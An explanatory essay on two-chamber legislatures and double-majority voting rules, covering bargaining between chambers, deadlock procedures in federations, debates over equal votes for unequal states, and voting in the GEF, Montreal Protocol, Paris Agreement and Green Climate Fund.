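1. If the upper chamber refuses, it can demand €71.4 million in the next round. That is worth 90 percent as much to it now, or €64.3 million, so it may as well accept.
2. The lower chamber would accept that demand, which leaves it €28.6 million. Waiting another round to get €35.7 million would be worth only 80 percent as much, which is also €28.6 million.

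In general, if $\delta_L$ and $\delta_U$ are the values that the lower and upper chambers place on a one-round delay, here 0.8 and 0.9, the lower chamber's share when it makes the first offer is

$$x_L = \frac{1-\delta_U}{1-\delta_L\delta_U}$$

If the two chambers' patience values were swapped, the lower chamber would be the more patient one and would keep €71.4 million instead of €35.7 million. Who makes the first offer matters less. If the upper chamber made it, the lower chamber's share would fall from €35.7 million to €28.6 million.

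In this example the chambers agree at once. Real shuttles take longer. Tsebelis and Money attribute this to uncertainty, since a chamber may refuse an offer to find out how impatient the other is. *Bicameral Negotiations* applies the model to France. The model fits best when both chambers want some version of the bill, because a chamber that prefers the existing law has no reason to hurry.

The result also depends on how the shuttle ends. Catapano reports that Tsebelis and Money found that an upper chamber gains influence from each additional reading if the lower chamber has the final decision. An upper chamber without a veto can therefore still win concessions by threatening delay. In the example, a lower chamber that could impose its own version after one more round could concede up to €20 million to avoid the wait and be no worse off. If it had to wait two rounds, it could concede up to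 €36 million.

If a committee or joint sitting makes the final decision instead, the chamber that would be stronger there loses influence with each additional round. If the number of rounds is fixed, the chamber where the bill starts has an advantage.

### Committees with members from both chambers

Russell (2012) describes joint committees as a common feature of two-chamber legislatures. In the US Congress, each chamber appoints negotiators to a conference committee for a single bill, usually from the committees that worked on it. A majority of each chamber's negotiators must approve the compromise, so sending more negotiators gives a chamber no extra weight. Both chambers then accept or reject the text without amending it, which lets the negotiators choose the version they like best among those that both chambers would accept.

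Conference committees used to write the final versions of many major American laws. They dealt with dozens of bills in each two-year Congress in the early 1990s, but with about ten or fewer per Congress since 2011. Party leaders now more often negotiate in private and then have one chamber pass the agreed text as an amendment to the other's bill. Setting up a conference gives opponents more chances to delay a bill or force awkward votes. For many less controversial bills, one chamber accepts the other's version unchanged. The decline of conferences has shifted influence from committee members to party leaders, without clearly favouring either chamber.

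Germany's mediation committee is permanent and decides by a majority of all members present. Parties can therefore combine their votes across the two chambers, which American negotiators cannot do. Each chamber sends the same number of members, which favours the Bundesrat because it would be heavily outnumbered in a joint sitting with the Bundestag.

In Switzerland, a disputed bill goes back and forth between the two chambers, and each can consider it up to three times. If they still disagree, 13 members from each chamber meet to propose a compromise. If either chamber rejects it, the bill fails. Neither chamber can use its size to overrule the other, so the procedure favours whichever side is more content with the existing law.

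### Overrides by the lower chamber

An override gives the lower chamber the final decision. *Bicameral Parliamentary Systems* links the lower chamber's superiority to cabinet government, because a cabinet cannot answer to two chambers. In France, if shuttling the bill between the chambers and a joint committee of seven members from each both fail to produce agreement, the government can ask the National Assembly to decide after one more reading in each chamber. This procedure favours a government with a majority in the Assembly. Even so, both chambers have agreed on the large majority of French laws since 1959.

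British governments have rarely used their override. Russell counts three uses between 1911 and 1999, although the usual list includes five laws from that period and two more by 2004. The override still influences the Lords when it is not used, because its members know that the Commons can eventually win and usually give way first. The override does not cover bills that start in the Lords or secondary legislation (the detailed rules that ministers make under existing laws), so the Lords can block these outright.

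### Joint sittings and new elections

In a joint sitting, members of both chambers vote together, with one vote each. India's Lok Sabha has 543 seats and its Rajya Sabha 245. If every member voted, a bill would need 395 of the 788 votes. A bill backed by 300 Lok Sabha members would need only 95 members of the Rajya Sabha, or 39 percent. The Lok Sabha has enough members to pass a bill even if the whole Rajya Sabha opposes it, while the Rajya Sabha has too few to pass one alone.

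India's president can call a joint sitting if one chamber rejects a bill passed by the other, if the two cannot agree on amendments, or if the chamber receiving the bill has not passed it after six months. The procedure does not cover constitutional amendments or money bills. India has used it three times, in 1961, 1978 and 2002, and all three bills passed. In 2002 the Rajya Sabha rejected an anti-terrorism bill, but the joint sitting approved it by 425 votes to 296.

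A joint sitting of Australia's parliament removes the Senate's veto. The House has 150 members and the Senate 76, so a bill needs 114 votes to pass. Labor had 94 House members and 29 senators in 2025, so it could have passed a bill at a joint sitting without help from any other party, although it was ten votes short of a majority in the Senate. Small states would still have had more votes than their populations justify. Tasmania has 17 of the 226 members, or 7.5 percent, but about 2 percent of the people.

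Australia's two chambers can hold a joint sitting only after a double dissolution, which sends both to an election. This favours a prime minister who can choose a good moment to face the voters, but it is risky. Only one of the seven double dissolutions led to a joint sitting, and the opposition won power after two of them.

The success rates in these records are not comparable, because conference committees often handled bills that most members of both chambers wanted, while joint sittings deal with bills that one chamber has refused. The records also omit compromises that a party makes early because it expects to lose a joint sitting.

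### Seven federations compared

Fernandes distinguishes senatorial chambers, whose members represent the people of each state, from ambassadorial ones, whose members represent the state governments. Germany's is the only ambassadorial chamber in the table.

| Country | Weight of units | Type of member | Powers of the upper chamber | How a deadlock ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Two senators per state | Directly elected, votes individually | Equal on laws, with sole power to approve treaties and appointments | Shuttle or conference committee; without agreement the bill fails |
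| Australia | Twelve senators per state, two per mainland territory | Directly elected by proportional representation | Nearly equal, but cannot start money bills or amend some of them | Election for both chambers, then a joint sitting |
| Germany | Three to six votes per state | State ministers, who vote as a block | Veto over laws that need consent, objection to others | Mediation committee; the Bundestag can override an objection but not a veto |
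| Switzerland | Two members per canton, one per half-canton | Directly elected, votes individually | Equal | Up to three readings in each chamber, then a joint committee; without agreement the bill fails |
| Canada | One to 24 senators per province or territory, fixed by the constitution | Appointed on the prime minister's advice | Nearly equal on ordinary laws, but can only delay constitutional amendments | Shuttle; the government can have four or eight senators added |
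| Austria | Three to twelve members per state, by population | Elected by state parliaments | Can delay most laws and veto constitutional changes that reduce the states' powers | The lower chamber passes the law again |
| India | One to 31 members per state, roughly by population | Mostly elected by state legislatures, with twelve presidential appointees | Equal on ordinary laws and constitutional amendments, but can only delay money bills | Joint sitting for ordinary laws; constitutional amendments fail |

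## Arguments for and against equal votes for unequal states

Austria and India allot the seats in their upper chambers roughly by population, and both are working federations. A federation can therefore work without equal votes, so defenders of equal votes need a reason beyond federalism itself. They have argued that independent states would not have joined on other terms, that small states need protection, that requiring a second majority improves the laws, and that each state is a community with its own claim to representation.

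### The price of agreement

In *Federalist 39* (1788), Madison argued that each state ratified the Constitution as a sovereign body and could be bound only by its own voluntary act, not by a majority of the American people or of the states. In *Federalist 62*, he argued that the small states were unlikely to accept a government closer to the large states' wishes. The large states could therefore choose only between the proposed government and a worse one, and he advised them to embrace "the lesser evil".

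This is good advice for a negotiator, but it does not show that the terms were fair. Suppose the small states had held out for three senators each while the large states got two. If the large states had still preferred that to having no union, they would have had the same reason to accept it.

Baker and Dinkin object in *The Senate* (1997) that "historical explanation is not contemporary justification". They point out that the Supreme Court accepts the founding bargain as an excuse for the US Senate but not for the states' own senates. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the Court required both chambers of a state legislature to have districts of roughly equal population and held that history alone cannot justify departing from this rule.

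Defenders can answer that the bargain was also a promise. The small states gave up their equal votes in the old Congress, and in return the Constitution guaranteed them equality in the Senate. This is a serious reason not to take that equality away without their consent or some compensation, but a weaker one for people who had no part in the promise. In a passage quoted in *Senate Democracy*, John Locke had already noticed that representation can become "very unequal and disproportionate to the reasons it was at first established".

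When California joined the Union in 1850, the census counted about 93,000 people there, hardly more than in Delaware. Nobody was then deciding how many senators a state of 39 million should have. In *More on the Unprincipled Nature of the Senate*, Primus (2018) accepts that unequal constituencies can be justified in some circumstances, but finds nothing about the United States of 2018 that justifies the Senate's. More than a third of the represented population elected only eight of the hundred senators.

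A promise also gives no guidance to a new federation that has not made one.

### Whether people in small states need protection

The argument that equal votes protect small states has three premises: people in small states share important interests that other people lack, a national majority would threaten those interests, and extra votes would defend them.

In *Remarks on Improving the Constitution* (2006), the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl challenged the first premise. He pointed out that the Constitution protects the basic rights of citizens in small and large states equally, and he found no convincing case that any other fundamental interest needed protection. Wyoming received about a third more federal money per person than California, according to the estimate he used, but he doubted that this protected a fundamental interest.

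*The End of the Two-Senators-per-State Rule*, by Neil Buchanan, reports a similar argument from Primus, who asks why 600,000 people in Wyoming deserve more influence than 600,000 people in Queens or the Rio Grande Valley. He thinks interests belong to regions rather than states.

Equal seats protect a small state only if many other states share its objection, because a majority can still single out one state. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site it would study for storing the country's nuclear waste. Nevada objected, but its two senators had only two of the Senate's hundred votes and could not prevent the decision.

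Equal votes improve a small state's chance of having an unusually powerful senator, though a state cannot count on having one. Nevada eventually benefited when Harry Reid became Senate majority leader and helped stop the funding for Yucca Mountain.

Equal votes also do nothing for minorities who live in large states, or for those who are outnumbered in every state. Dahl, as quoted in the Mises Review, wrote that the Senate gave "absolutely no protection to the interests of slaves" and sometimes protected the most privileged minorities instead. The reviewer, though otherwise hostile to the book, agreed with him about slavery. In 1847, for example, the House voted to ban slavery from any land taken from Mexico, but the Senate, where slave states had at least half of the seats, removed the ban. *The US Senate* (Robin, 2013) argues that even some delegates from large states saw merit in equal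 votes because they wanted to protect a propertied minority.

Defenders of the Senate often predict that cities would ignore everyone else if seats followed population. Neil Buchanan replies that state legislatures have worked under that rule since 1964. He sees no evidence that Boston's representatives neglect the rest of Massachusetts, or that California's legislature neglects farmers. The comparison is sensible, but he relies on general impressions and on the lack of a systematic case against the legislatures. Equal districts did move public money away from the counties that had been overrepresented, but this shows only that those counties lost an advantage, not that the majority mistreated them.

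### Two chambers instead of a larger majority

International IDEA's *Bicameralism Primer* lists expert review and a check on the lower chamber among the benefits of a second chamber. These benefits would matter to people in large states too.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the idea precise in *The Bicameral Legislature*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They worried about laws that benefit a minority at everyone else's expense. A minority that cares strongly about one law can get it passed by trading votes on others. If each member represents one district, a coalition needs just over half of the voters in just over half of the districts, so about a quarter of all voters can control a single chamber.

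A second chamber elected from the same districts changes nothing, because the same quarter of the voters controls both chambers. If the districts cross instead, each member's voters are spread evenly over all the districts of the other chamber. A coalition then needs more than a quarter of the voters in total, because it needs a quarter for each chamber and only some voters count towards both.

A coalition's leaders might try to save effort by recruiting only voters who count in both chambers. But each of these voters would be hard to replace and could demand twice the usual price. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expect the two groups to overlap only by chance. If a bill needs a share *q* of the members in each chamber, the coalition's expected share of all voters is

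$$V = \frac{q}{2} + \frac{q}{2} - \left(\frac{q}{2}\right)^2 = q - \frac{q^2}{4}$$

*Towards a theory of bicameralism* (Grofman, Brunell and Feld, 2012) restates the calculation for simple majorities. The table adds the results for a three-quarters rule.

| Legislature | Voters needed if half of the members must agree | Voters needed if three quarters must agree |
|---|---|---|
| One chamber | 25% | 37.5% |
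| Two chambers, same districts | 25% | 37.5% |
| Two chambers, crossing districts | 44% | 61% |

A single chamber would need a seven-eighths majority rule to reach the same 44 percent. But that rule would also block measures that most people moderately favour and the rest moderately oppose, such as an ordinary change to the criminal law. Two crossing chambers usually pass such measures, because a majority spread across the country normally has a majority in each chamber. Buchanan and Tullock see this as the advantage of two chambers over a supermajority rule. They accept that negotiating in two chambers takes more effort than in one, and they see little justification for the second chamber unless its basis of representation is significantly different.

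The argument therefore supports giving the two chambers different constituencies, but it doesn't support constituencies with unequal populations. American constituencies hardly cross, because each House district lies within a single state. If all states had the same population, a coalition with bare majorities in every district of just over half the states would win both chambers with about a quarter of the voters. Buchanan and Tullock think the US Senate still stops some bills that a minority could get through the House, but that it is a much weaker safeguard than crossing districts.

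They also show that chambers can have different numbers of seats for each area without favouring anyone overall. Area A could elect five members of the lower chamber and one of the upper, while area B elects one member of the lower chamber and five of the upper.

The two chambers can differ without giving states equal votes. *Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition* (2020) proposes choosing the second chamber by lot. Baker and Dinkin would give states Senate seats in proportion to population and require a supermajority there, which would keep the extra obstacle to legislation but share it equally. Madison's case for a wiser and steadier Senate in *The Federalist 62* depends on its small size and long terms, so it would apply just as well to a chamber with proportional seats.

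### Stable majorities and existing law

William Riker's argument about unstable majorities concerns a different problem. A majority can be unstable even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose three equal parties in one chamber rank three uses for the same money:

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roads | Schools | Tax cut |
| 2 | Schools | Tax cut | Roads |
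| 3 | Tax cut | Roads | Schools |

Two parties prefer roads to schools, two prefer schools to a tax cut, and two prefer a tax cut to roads. Whatever the chamber chooses, a majority prefers another option, so the result may depend on who sets the agenda or when the voting stops.

With a second chamber in which most members prefer roads to schools and schools to a tax cut, the policy is stable once the legislature has chosen roads. The first chamber may vote for a tax cut, but the second will refuse. Grofman and colleagues explain that this stability depends on the two chambers having different distributions of opinion, and that the effect resembles that of a supermajority rule.

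The same veto can preserve a policy that neither chamber likes best. Suppose most members of the second chamber instead prefer a tax cut to schools and schools to roads. If the money now goes to schools, the first chamber will vote to move it to roads and the second will vote for a tax cut. Each will reject the other's proposal, so the existing policy of funding schools will continue.

Law & Liberty's *Testing the Logic of Veto Points* sets out the general argument that an added veto can only reduce the number of laws. If one chamber would enact *N* laws and a second rejects *n* of them, *N* − *n* remain. American Progressives opposed second chambers for this reason in the early twentieth century, and one of them, Senator George Norris, helped persuade Nebraska to abolish its own. The subtraction is too simple to predict how many laws will pass, because the first chamber will write different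 bills if it expects a veto. It also does not show whether the *n* rejected laws were good or bad.

Madison thought the risk worth taking. Besides complaining about too many laws, he argued that constant changes in the law gave an unfair advantage to rich and well-informed people, who could follow the changes and profit from them. But a chamber that can block new laws can also block the repeal of old ones. That power was easier to see as a protection in 1788, when there were no federal laws under the new Constitution, than it is in a country with thousands of them.

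### States as communities with their own claim

States might also be owed an equal vote. In *Federalist 39* Madison described the states as "political and co-equal societies", and he later wrote that their equal votes recognized the sovereignty they kept and helped preserve it. He thought large states should value this as much as small ones, since they were just as anxious not to merge into a single republic.

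The opposing view is that only persons have claims and a state matters because of the people in it. *Reynolds v. Sims* takes this view of representation within a state, holding that each citizen has a right to a vote of equal weight.

*Federalist 39* can support either side, because Madison asked separately where a government gets its powers and on whom it uses them. The Senate was federal because it got its powers from the states, but the new government's laws would act directly on individuals, which made the government national in that respect. Counting governments is fairly natural when a decision binds only governments, but people have a stronger case for being counted equally when a decision taxes or imprisons them.

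A community's claim to govern itself is also different from a claim to an equal share in governing others. Limits on the central government's powers protect self-government, and equal votes can weaken it. Baker and Dinkin calculated that in 1990 California had 29.7 times Rhode Island's population but only 7.4 times its voting power in Congress as a whole. They object that this leaves large states with too little power to block federal laws that impose a single policy on all states.

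One can take communities seriously and still believe that all rights belong to individuals. The political scientist Alfred Stepan argues that some people can exercise their rights fully only as members of a group. In *Federalism and Democracy* (1999), he doubts that Catalans could have become full democratic citizens of Spain without public status for their language. He would allow such group rights only if they do not violate individual rights. This is a good argument for Catalan schools and courts, but it does not imply that Catalonia should have as many senators as a region several times its size.

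### Federations that constrain national majorities

Stepan mainly examines how far different federations limit what a national majority can do. He calls a federation "demos-constraining" to the extent that it restricts the demos, the whole body of citizens. Besides the party system, he looks at three features of a constitution: how unequally the upper chamber represents citizens, how much that chamber can decide, and how many subjects the constitution reserves to the states.

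All federations constrain the demos, the people as a whole, but to very different degrees. Stepan measured the inequality of upper chambers with the Gini index, which is 0 when seats match population and approaches 1 when one state or province has all the seats.

| Country | Gini index of the upper chamber |
|---|---|
| Belgium | Close to 0 |
| India | 0.10 |
| Spain | 0.31 |
| United States | Almost 0.50 |
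| Brazil | 0.52 |

Brazil was the most constraining federation he found. Senators representing 13 percent of its voters could block ordinary laws, and its constitution covered so much in detail that many other decisions needed a supermajority.

Riker thought such constraints were basically good, because they could protect individual rights from a populist majority. Stepan answers that liberty, equality and effective government all matter to a democracy. He also notes that Riker himself acknowledged that states can use their protected powers to restrict people's freedom, as southern states in the US did. *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* (2026), a summary of an article in the journal *Publius*, likewise describes federalism as only a conditional check on leaders who try to concentrate power.

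Stepan does not oppose federalism. In 1999, every long-standing democracy that combined several nations and regional languages was a federation: Switzerland, Canada, Belgium, Spain and India. He admits that this correlation does not prove causation. The breakup of three federations in communist Europe into 22 countries is also a warning.

But Stepan denies that such countries need equal votes, and India is his best evidence. Between 1962 and 1987, India created six new states for communities in the north-east, mostly out of Assam, where some groups were fighting for independence. The new states had barely one percent of India's people. Under the American rule of equal votes, they would have received about a quarter of the seats in the upper chamber, and he thinks the other states would never have agreed to create them on those terms.

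### From provinces to countries

India has more than 100,000 people for each person in Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, a far wider gap than between California and Wyoming. Countries also differ from one another in language, law and type of government far more than provinces do, and they can usually leave an organisation more easily than a province can leave a federation.

The argument from agreement partly holds for a global body. Countries are more independent than the American states were in 1787, and nobody can make them join. But large countries can refuse too, and often lose less by doing so than small ones. The argument therefore supports whatever terms both groups will accept, which need not include equal votes. There is also little evidence that equal votes would be enough to get countries to join. Stepan observes that no fully independent democratic nation-states have come together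 in a lasting federation since the French Revolution.

Freedom to leave weakens the objection that a bargain should not bind later generations. Stepan expected the European Union to keep a presumption of free exit, and the United Kingdom left in 2020. A member that could leave but chooses to stay has, in a sense, renewed its consent. This argument is less convincing for a small country that depends on the organisation's money or market. Easy exit may also strengthen the large members, whose departure would do the most damage.

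Dictatorships raise another problem with consent. Madison said that the people of each state assented to the Constitution through deputies elected for that purpose. If people cannot remove their government, its signature on an agreement is poor evidence that they consented to it.

The argument that equal votes protect minorities is easier to defend among countries than among American states. Dahl could rely on a constitution that guaranteed the same basic rights in Wyoming and California, but there is no comparable guarantee between countries. A small country may also have a language or legal system that exists nowhere else. Some small countries meet Madison's condition of a common interest in particular danger. Low-lying island states, for instance, face a threat from rising seas that most large countries do not. That supports giving them a special say on climate policy, but it doesn't support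 giving all small countries a special say on everything, because countries such as Liechtenstein and Tuvalu share little except their size.

Minorities without a country would gain nothing from a rule that gave every country one vote. There are probably more than 30 million Kurds, divided mainly among Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, and none of those governments represents a Kurdish majority. The Kurds would therefore have no vote of their own, even though Tuvalu would have one.

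The argument that two chambers improve decisions is weaker if each government casts both its country's vote and its population's votes. Buchanan and Tullock's safeguard works because a coalition has to win over different people in each chamber. If the same government casts both sets of votes, a deal with it secures its support in both counts. A double majority still requires a broader coalition than either count alone, but it no longer brings a second group of representatives into the negotiations. Electing separate representatives for the population count would restore some of the safeguard.

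The claim of communities is strongest at the global level, because most countries already govern themselves more fully than any province does. But the claim depends on the community governing itself. A dictator who votes for a country may express only his own view, even if his people have as distinct a language and culture as any democracy's.

Even a genuine claim to recognition does not determine how many votes a community should have. Equal votes would give the same recognition to 10,000 people as to more than a billion, and a country that split in two would double its representation. Someone could accept that Tuvalu has its own claim to recognition and still prefer a graded scale like the German one.

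## International bodies that already require two majorities

Countries already make some joint decisions by double majority. The Council of the European Union, for example, counts both member states and their populations. Bodies open to all countries tend to base the second count on money, emissions or a majority within a particular group of countries, and seldom on population. The choice depends on whose cooperation the other countries needed when they negotiated the rule.

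### Countries and contributions in the Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for projects in poorer countries that benefit the environment worldwide, such as protecting rare species or cutting greenhouse gas emissions. In June 2026, its more than 180 member countries agreed on priorities for spending another $3.9 billion, according to Global Government Forum's *Countries approve US$3.9bn funding package for environmental projects worldwide* (2026).

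The Council of the Global Environment Facility (GEF) has 32 members: 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries, and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Most of them represent several countries. The Council decides by consensus, but any member may demand a formal vote if consensus fails. Under the *Rules of Procedure for the GEF Council* (2024), 60 percent of the participating countries must then support the proposal, and the countries in favor must together have made 60 percent of all contributions. A Council member can cast a different vote for each country it represents, whereas a German state has to cast all its Bundesrat votes the same way.

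Both percentages are of the total, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. In 2011 the GEF had 182 participants, so 110 had to agree to a decision and 73 could block it. Donors that had given more than 40 percent of the money could also block it, however few they were. Neither count is weighted by population.

The rule came out of a conflict between donors and recipients. *Principles or Principals?* (Marcoux, Peeters and Tierney, 2011) explains that donors mainly wanted to address global problems such as climate change, while recipients cared more about economic development and local problems such as erosion and dirty water. During a pilot phase from 1991 to 1994, only countries that provided money could take part, and the World Bank dominated the work. Recipients wanted one vote per country, as in most United Nations bodies, while donors preferred votes in proportion to contributions,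 as at the World Bank.

Donors had the money, but they needed developing countries' cooperation to protect forests and limit future emissions there, and developing countries knew this, according to Jakobeit (2004), in *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank*. The 1992 climate and biodiversity treaties gave developing countries further leverage by accepting the Global Environment Facility (GEF) as their funding channel only provisionally and making a permanent role depend on reform. In 1994, 73 governments agreed to count both countries and contributions when voting on GEF decisions.

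Contributions count cumulatively from the pilot phase onwards, so a donor that stops paying keeps some of its voting weight for years, though its share shrinks as others pay more. A country that starts contributing late gains weight slowly.

In an early analysis, Marcoux and his co-authors found no immediate shift in spending to local environmental problems under the new rule and no substantial decline in the World Bank's role, although the GEF did begin to work with more agencies from 1999. They had predicted that recipients would use their veto to bring about both changes.

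One likely reason is that donors can threaten to give less if the Council rejects their policies. The double majority protects recipients from being outvoted in the Council, but donors negotiate their new contributions outside it every four years. In 2002 and 2003 the United States, Britain and France wanted the GEF to rate countries on how well they would carry out projects. Developing countries opposed this, and Germany and the Netherlands sided with them. The opponents had enough votes in the Council to block the ratings, but they reluctantly gave way.

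### Majorities of developed and developing countries under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without each country having to ratify the change. These decisions, called adjustments, bind even the countries that vote against them, so the voting rule matters more than it does in most treaties.

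Under the original text, an adjustment needed support from two thirds of the parties voting, and those in favour had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the chemicals. This gave the large industrial users a veto. In 1990 the parties agreed to replace the consumption requirement, and Article 2 now requires a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. As in the GEF, the parties vote only if they cannot reach a consensus.

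Developing countries used little of these chemicals in 1990, but their growing economies could have undone the cuts made elsewhere. To win their cooperation, developed countries also agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. According to the fund, its money pays for work such as closing or converting factories and training customs officers. The fund now also helps countries reduce hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many of the ozone-depleting chemicals but strongly warm the climate.

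An Executive Committee of seven developing and seven developed countries runs the fund, and the treaty's parties choose its members every year. Ecolex's *Decision XXXVII/19* (2025) records the choice they made on 7 November 2025 for the following year:

| Group | Members in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developing countries | Brazil, Cameroon, Cuba, India, Kuwait, Lesotho, Mexico |
| Developed countries | Australia, Austria, Belgium, France, Japan, Kazakhstan, United States |

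Lesotho, with about two million people, holds the chair and has the same vote as India. The groups are legal categories that don't match wealth exactly, since Kuwait is classed as developing and Kazakhstan as developed.

Jakobeit explains that if the committee cannot reach a consensus, a decision needs two thirds of its members and a majority of each group. With all 14 voting, two thirds means ten. Seven members from one group and three from the other would make ten, but the proposal would still fail because three is not a majority of seven. Four members of the same group can therefore block a decision. Without the requirement for a majority in each group, it would take five, so most of the protection comes from the two-thirds threshold.

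### The double threshold that started the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, used two counts only to determine when it would take effect. Article 21 required at least 55 parties to join, and those parties had to account for at least 55 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions, so neither 55 small countries nor a few large emitters could bring it into effect alone. Countries producing more than 45 percent of emissions could have blocked it by not joining, but China and the United States could not have done so by themselves, since together they produced about 38 percent by the figures used at the time. The treaty met both conditions in October 2016 and took effect the next month.

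The threshold protected countries from taking on obligations before enough large emitters had done the same. It did not allow a majority to bind other countries, because any country that refused to join stayed outside the treaty. The threshold does not apply to later decisions, which the parties make by consensus because they have never agreed on a voting rule. The treaty also remained in force when the United States left in 2020.

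### How the Green Climate Fund ended single-member vetoes

The Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries, began without a voting rule. Its Board has twelve members from developed countries and twelve from developing ones. The fund's founding document required the Board to decide by consensus and to develop a procedure for cases where consensus failed. A paper by the fund's staff, *Decision-Making Procedure for the Board in the Absence of Consensus* (2015), reviewed other organisations' voting systems, but the Board did not agree on a rule until 2019.

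Until then, a single member could stop a project. Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects* reports that Britain refused to support grants for rural development in Argentina and Paraguay in 2017. The next year the United States blocked a Chinese project, despite having gone back on a promise to give the fund $2 billion.

Developed countries at first wanted votes linked to contributions. *Intense discussions at GCF Board prior to adoption of decision on voting* (Bose, 2019) reports that developing countries rejected this in 2014 because it would have ended the equality of Board members. Developed countries later made new contributions conditional on the Board adopting some voting rule. Several developing-country members resented the pressure, but they also had a reason to end vetoes, which had blocked their projects. Brazil's member agreed that one person should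 not be able to block a decision.

The members then bargained over how many votes it should take to block a proposal. An early draft required two thirds of the whole Board and two thirds of each group, so five members of one group could have blocked a proposal if everyone voted. Egypt's member wanted three to be enough. Eight members negotiated through the night and settled on four, and the Board adopted the rule at about 3 am on 9 July 2019.

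According to the Green Climate Fund's *Report of the twenty-third meeting of the Board* (2019), a proposal needs the support of four fifths of the members present and voting, and it fails if four or more members of either group vote against it. If all 24 members vote, 20 must agree, so any five can block a proposal. The Multilateral Fund's committee has the same blocking thresholds, five members overall or four from one group, although the Board has ten more members.

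The rule treats developing countries as one group, although their interests differ. Jeremiah Sokan, the member from Liberia, complained that the least developed countries had only one seat on the Board and would find it much harder than others to block a decision. To do so, they need three allies from richer developing countries. The French-speaking cantons have a similar problem when Switzerland counts votes by canton.

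The Board used the procedure in 2021, in a dispute over how to measure the results of its projects. Bose (2021), in *Green Fund Board wrangles over decision-making procedures*, describes what happened:

1. The United States asked the two co-chairs to declare that all efforts to reach a consensus had failed, which would have allowed a vote on the policy.
2. The co-chairs ruled that agreement was still possible.
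3. Members from developed countries objected, so the Board voted on the ruling. Twelve members supported it, eight opposed it and four abstained, which was well short of four fifths.
4. A small group kept negotiating, and the Board adopted the policy by consensus on the last day of the meeting.

Egypt's member, Wael Aboulmagd, argued that the vote should never have taken place because members could challenge a ruling that consensus had failed, but not a ruling that consensus was still possible. A voting rule that applies only after consensus fails also needs a clear way to establish that consensus has failed, or members can argue about that instead of the proposal.

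### Why formal votes are rare

Jakobeit in 2004 and Marcoux and his co-authors in 2011 reported that the Council of the Global Environment Facility (GEF) had never held a formal vote. It came closest in the dispute over how to allocate money between countries. The GEF's evaluation office still says the Council makes all its decisions by consensus, so it probably hasn't voted since. The Multilateral Fund's committee also normally decided by consensus when Jakobeit wrote.

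The GEF's procedure discourages voting. Members must receive the text of a motion at one meeting and can normally vote on it only at the next, and the Council usually meets twice a year. But the voting rule can influence decisions without a vote. Jakobeit cites the political scientist Ngaire Woods, who found that the Council reached consensus partly by informally estimating how a vote would go. Marcoux and colleagues add that GEF staff know either donors or recipients could reject a project, and often drop proposals before they reach the Council.

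In the 2019 debate, a Green Climate Fund Board member argued that pure consensus let a member block a decision without explaining why. If a vote were possible, he or she said, that member would have to persuade others or risk losing. Members can also register disagreement without stopping a decision. At the Board's 40th meeting, the French member recorded his abstention on a project but let it pass, according to GCF Watch's *Day 3 of the 40th GCF Board Meeting*.

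The absence of votes does not prove that a double majority makes agreement easier. The World Bank's board rarely votes either, although rich countries held about 60 percent of its votes in 2004. The other members may go along with a decision because they know they would lose a vote. A double majority requires a proposal's supporters to win over enough of both sides, so it probably affects mainly the terms of the agreement.

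### What the second count measures

| Decision | First requirement | Second requirement | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEF Council vote | 60% of countries | 60% of contributions | Over 40% of countries, or donors of over 40% of the money |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Two thirds of parties voting | Majority of each group | Over a third of all parties voting, or half of either group |
| Multilateral Fund committee vote | Two thirds of members | Majority of each group | Any five members, or four from one group |
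| Start of the Paris Agreement | 55 parties | 55% of emissions | Countries with over 45% of emissions |
| Green Climate Fund Board vote | Four fifths of members voting | Fewer than four votes against from either group | Any five members, or four from one group |

The figures for the two fund boards assume that every member votes.

In these negotiations, the countries that won a special safeguard could have made the effort fail by staying out. Donors could have withheld money, developing countries could have kept using harmful chemicals, and a climate treaty would have had little effect without the large emitters. Some plans for an international AI project would likewise give more votes to the countries that contribute more.

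A population count would not have reassured the donors, because most people live in developing countries. It would also have done little for the least developed countries, which are poor and have a small share of the world's people. The choice of a second count therefore reflects bargaining power more than any principle of fair representation.

Governments also accept these rules for fairly narrow decisions. The GEF Council chooses projects and sets operating policies, but when it spends money under the climate and biodiversity treaties, the parties to those treaties set the priorities and decide which countries are eligible. Changing the GEF's founding document requires consensus. An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on a chemical already covered, but adding a chemical requires an amendment, which each country can decline to ratify.

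The Green Climate Fund's rule does not apply to decisions that would exclude a developing country from any type of finance, let donors restrict their money to certain regions or sectors, or change the voting rule itself. On these questions every Board member still has a veto. Losing a vote on one project does a government relatively little harm, but exclusion from a type of finance could affect every project it proposes afterwards.

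## Proposals for a two-chamber world parliament

Unlike these funds and treaties, the proposed world parliaments would give weight to population in voting, and their decisions would bind every country. The proposals start from the United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 member countries has one vote. The Assembly sets the UN's budget, but on most other matters it can only make recommendations. The Foreign Service Journal (2006) repeats a description of it as "one nation, one vote and no power". Reformers think the equal votes and the lack of power are connected, since large countries are unlikely to give real powers to a body in which small ones can outvote them.

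### Clark and Sohn's graded assembly

Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American lawyers, published *World Peace through World Law* in 1958. In *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, Baratta describes it as a series of amendments to the UN Charter that would disarm every country and replace the Security Council with an executive without vetoes. Voters would elect the members of the General Assembly, who would no longer take instructions from governments.

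Under Clark and Sohn's plan, each country's seats would have risen with its population, but in steps. China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States would each have had 30 of the 568 seats, and the next eight countries 15 each, according to *The General Assembly*, a chapter of a 2020 book by Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Dahl and Maja Groff. These twelve had 71 percent of the member countries' population in 1960 but would have had 42 percent of the seats. Clark and Sohn left out other criteria, such as national income, because they expected complications and invidious distinctions.

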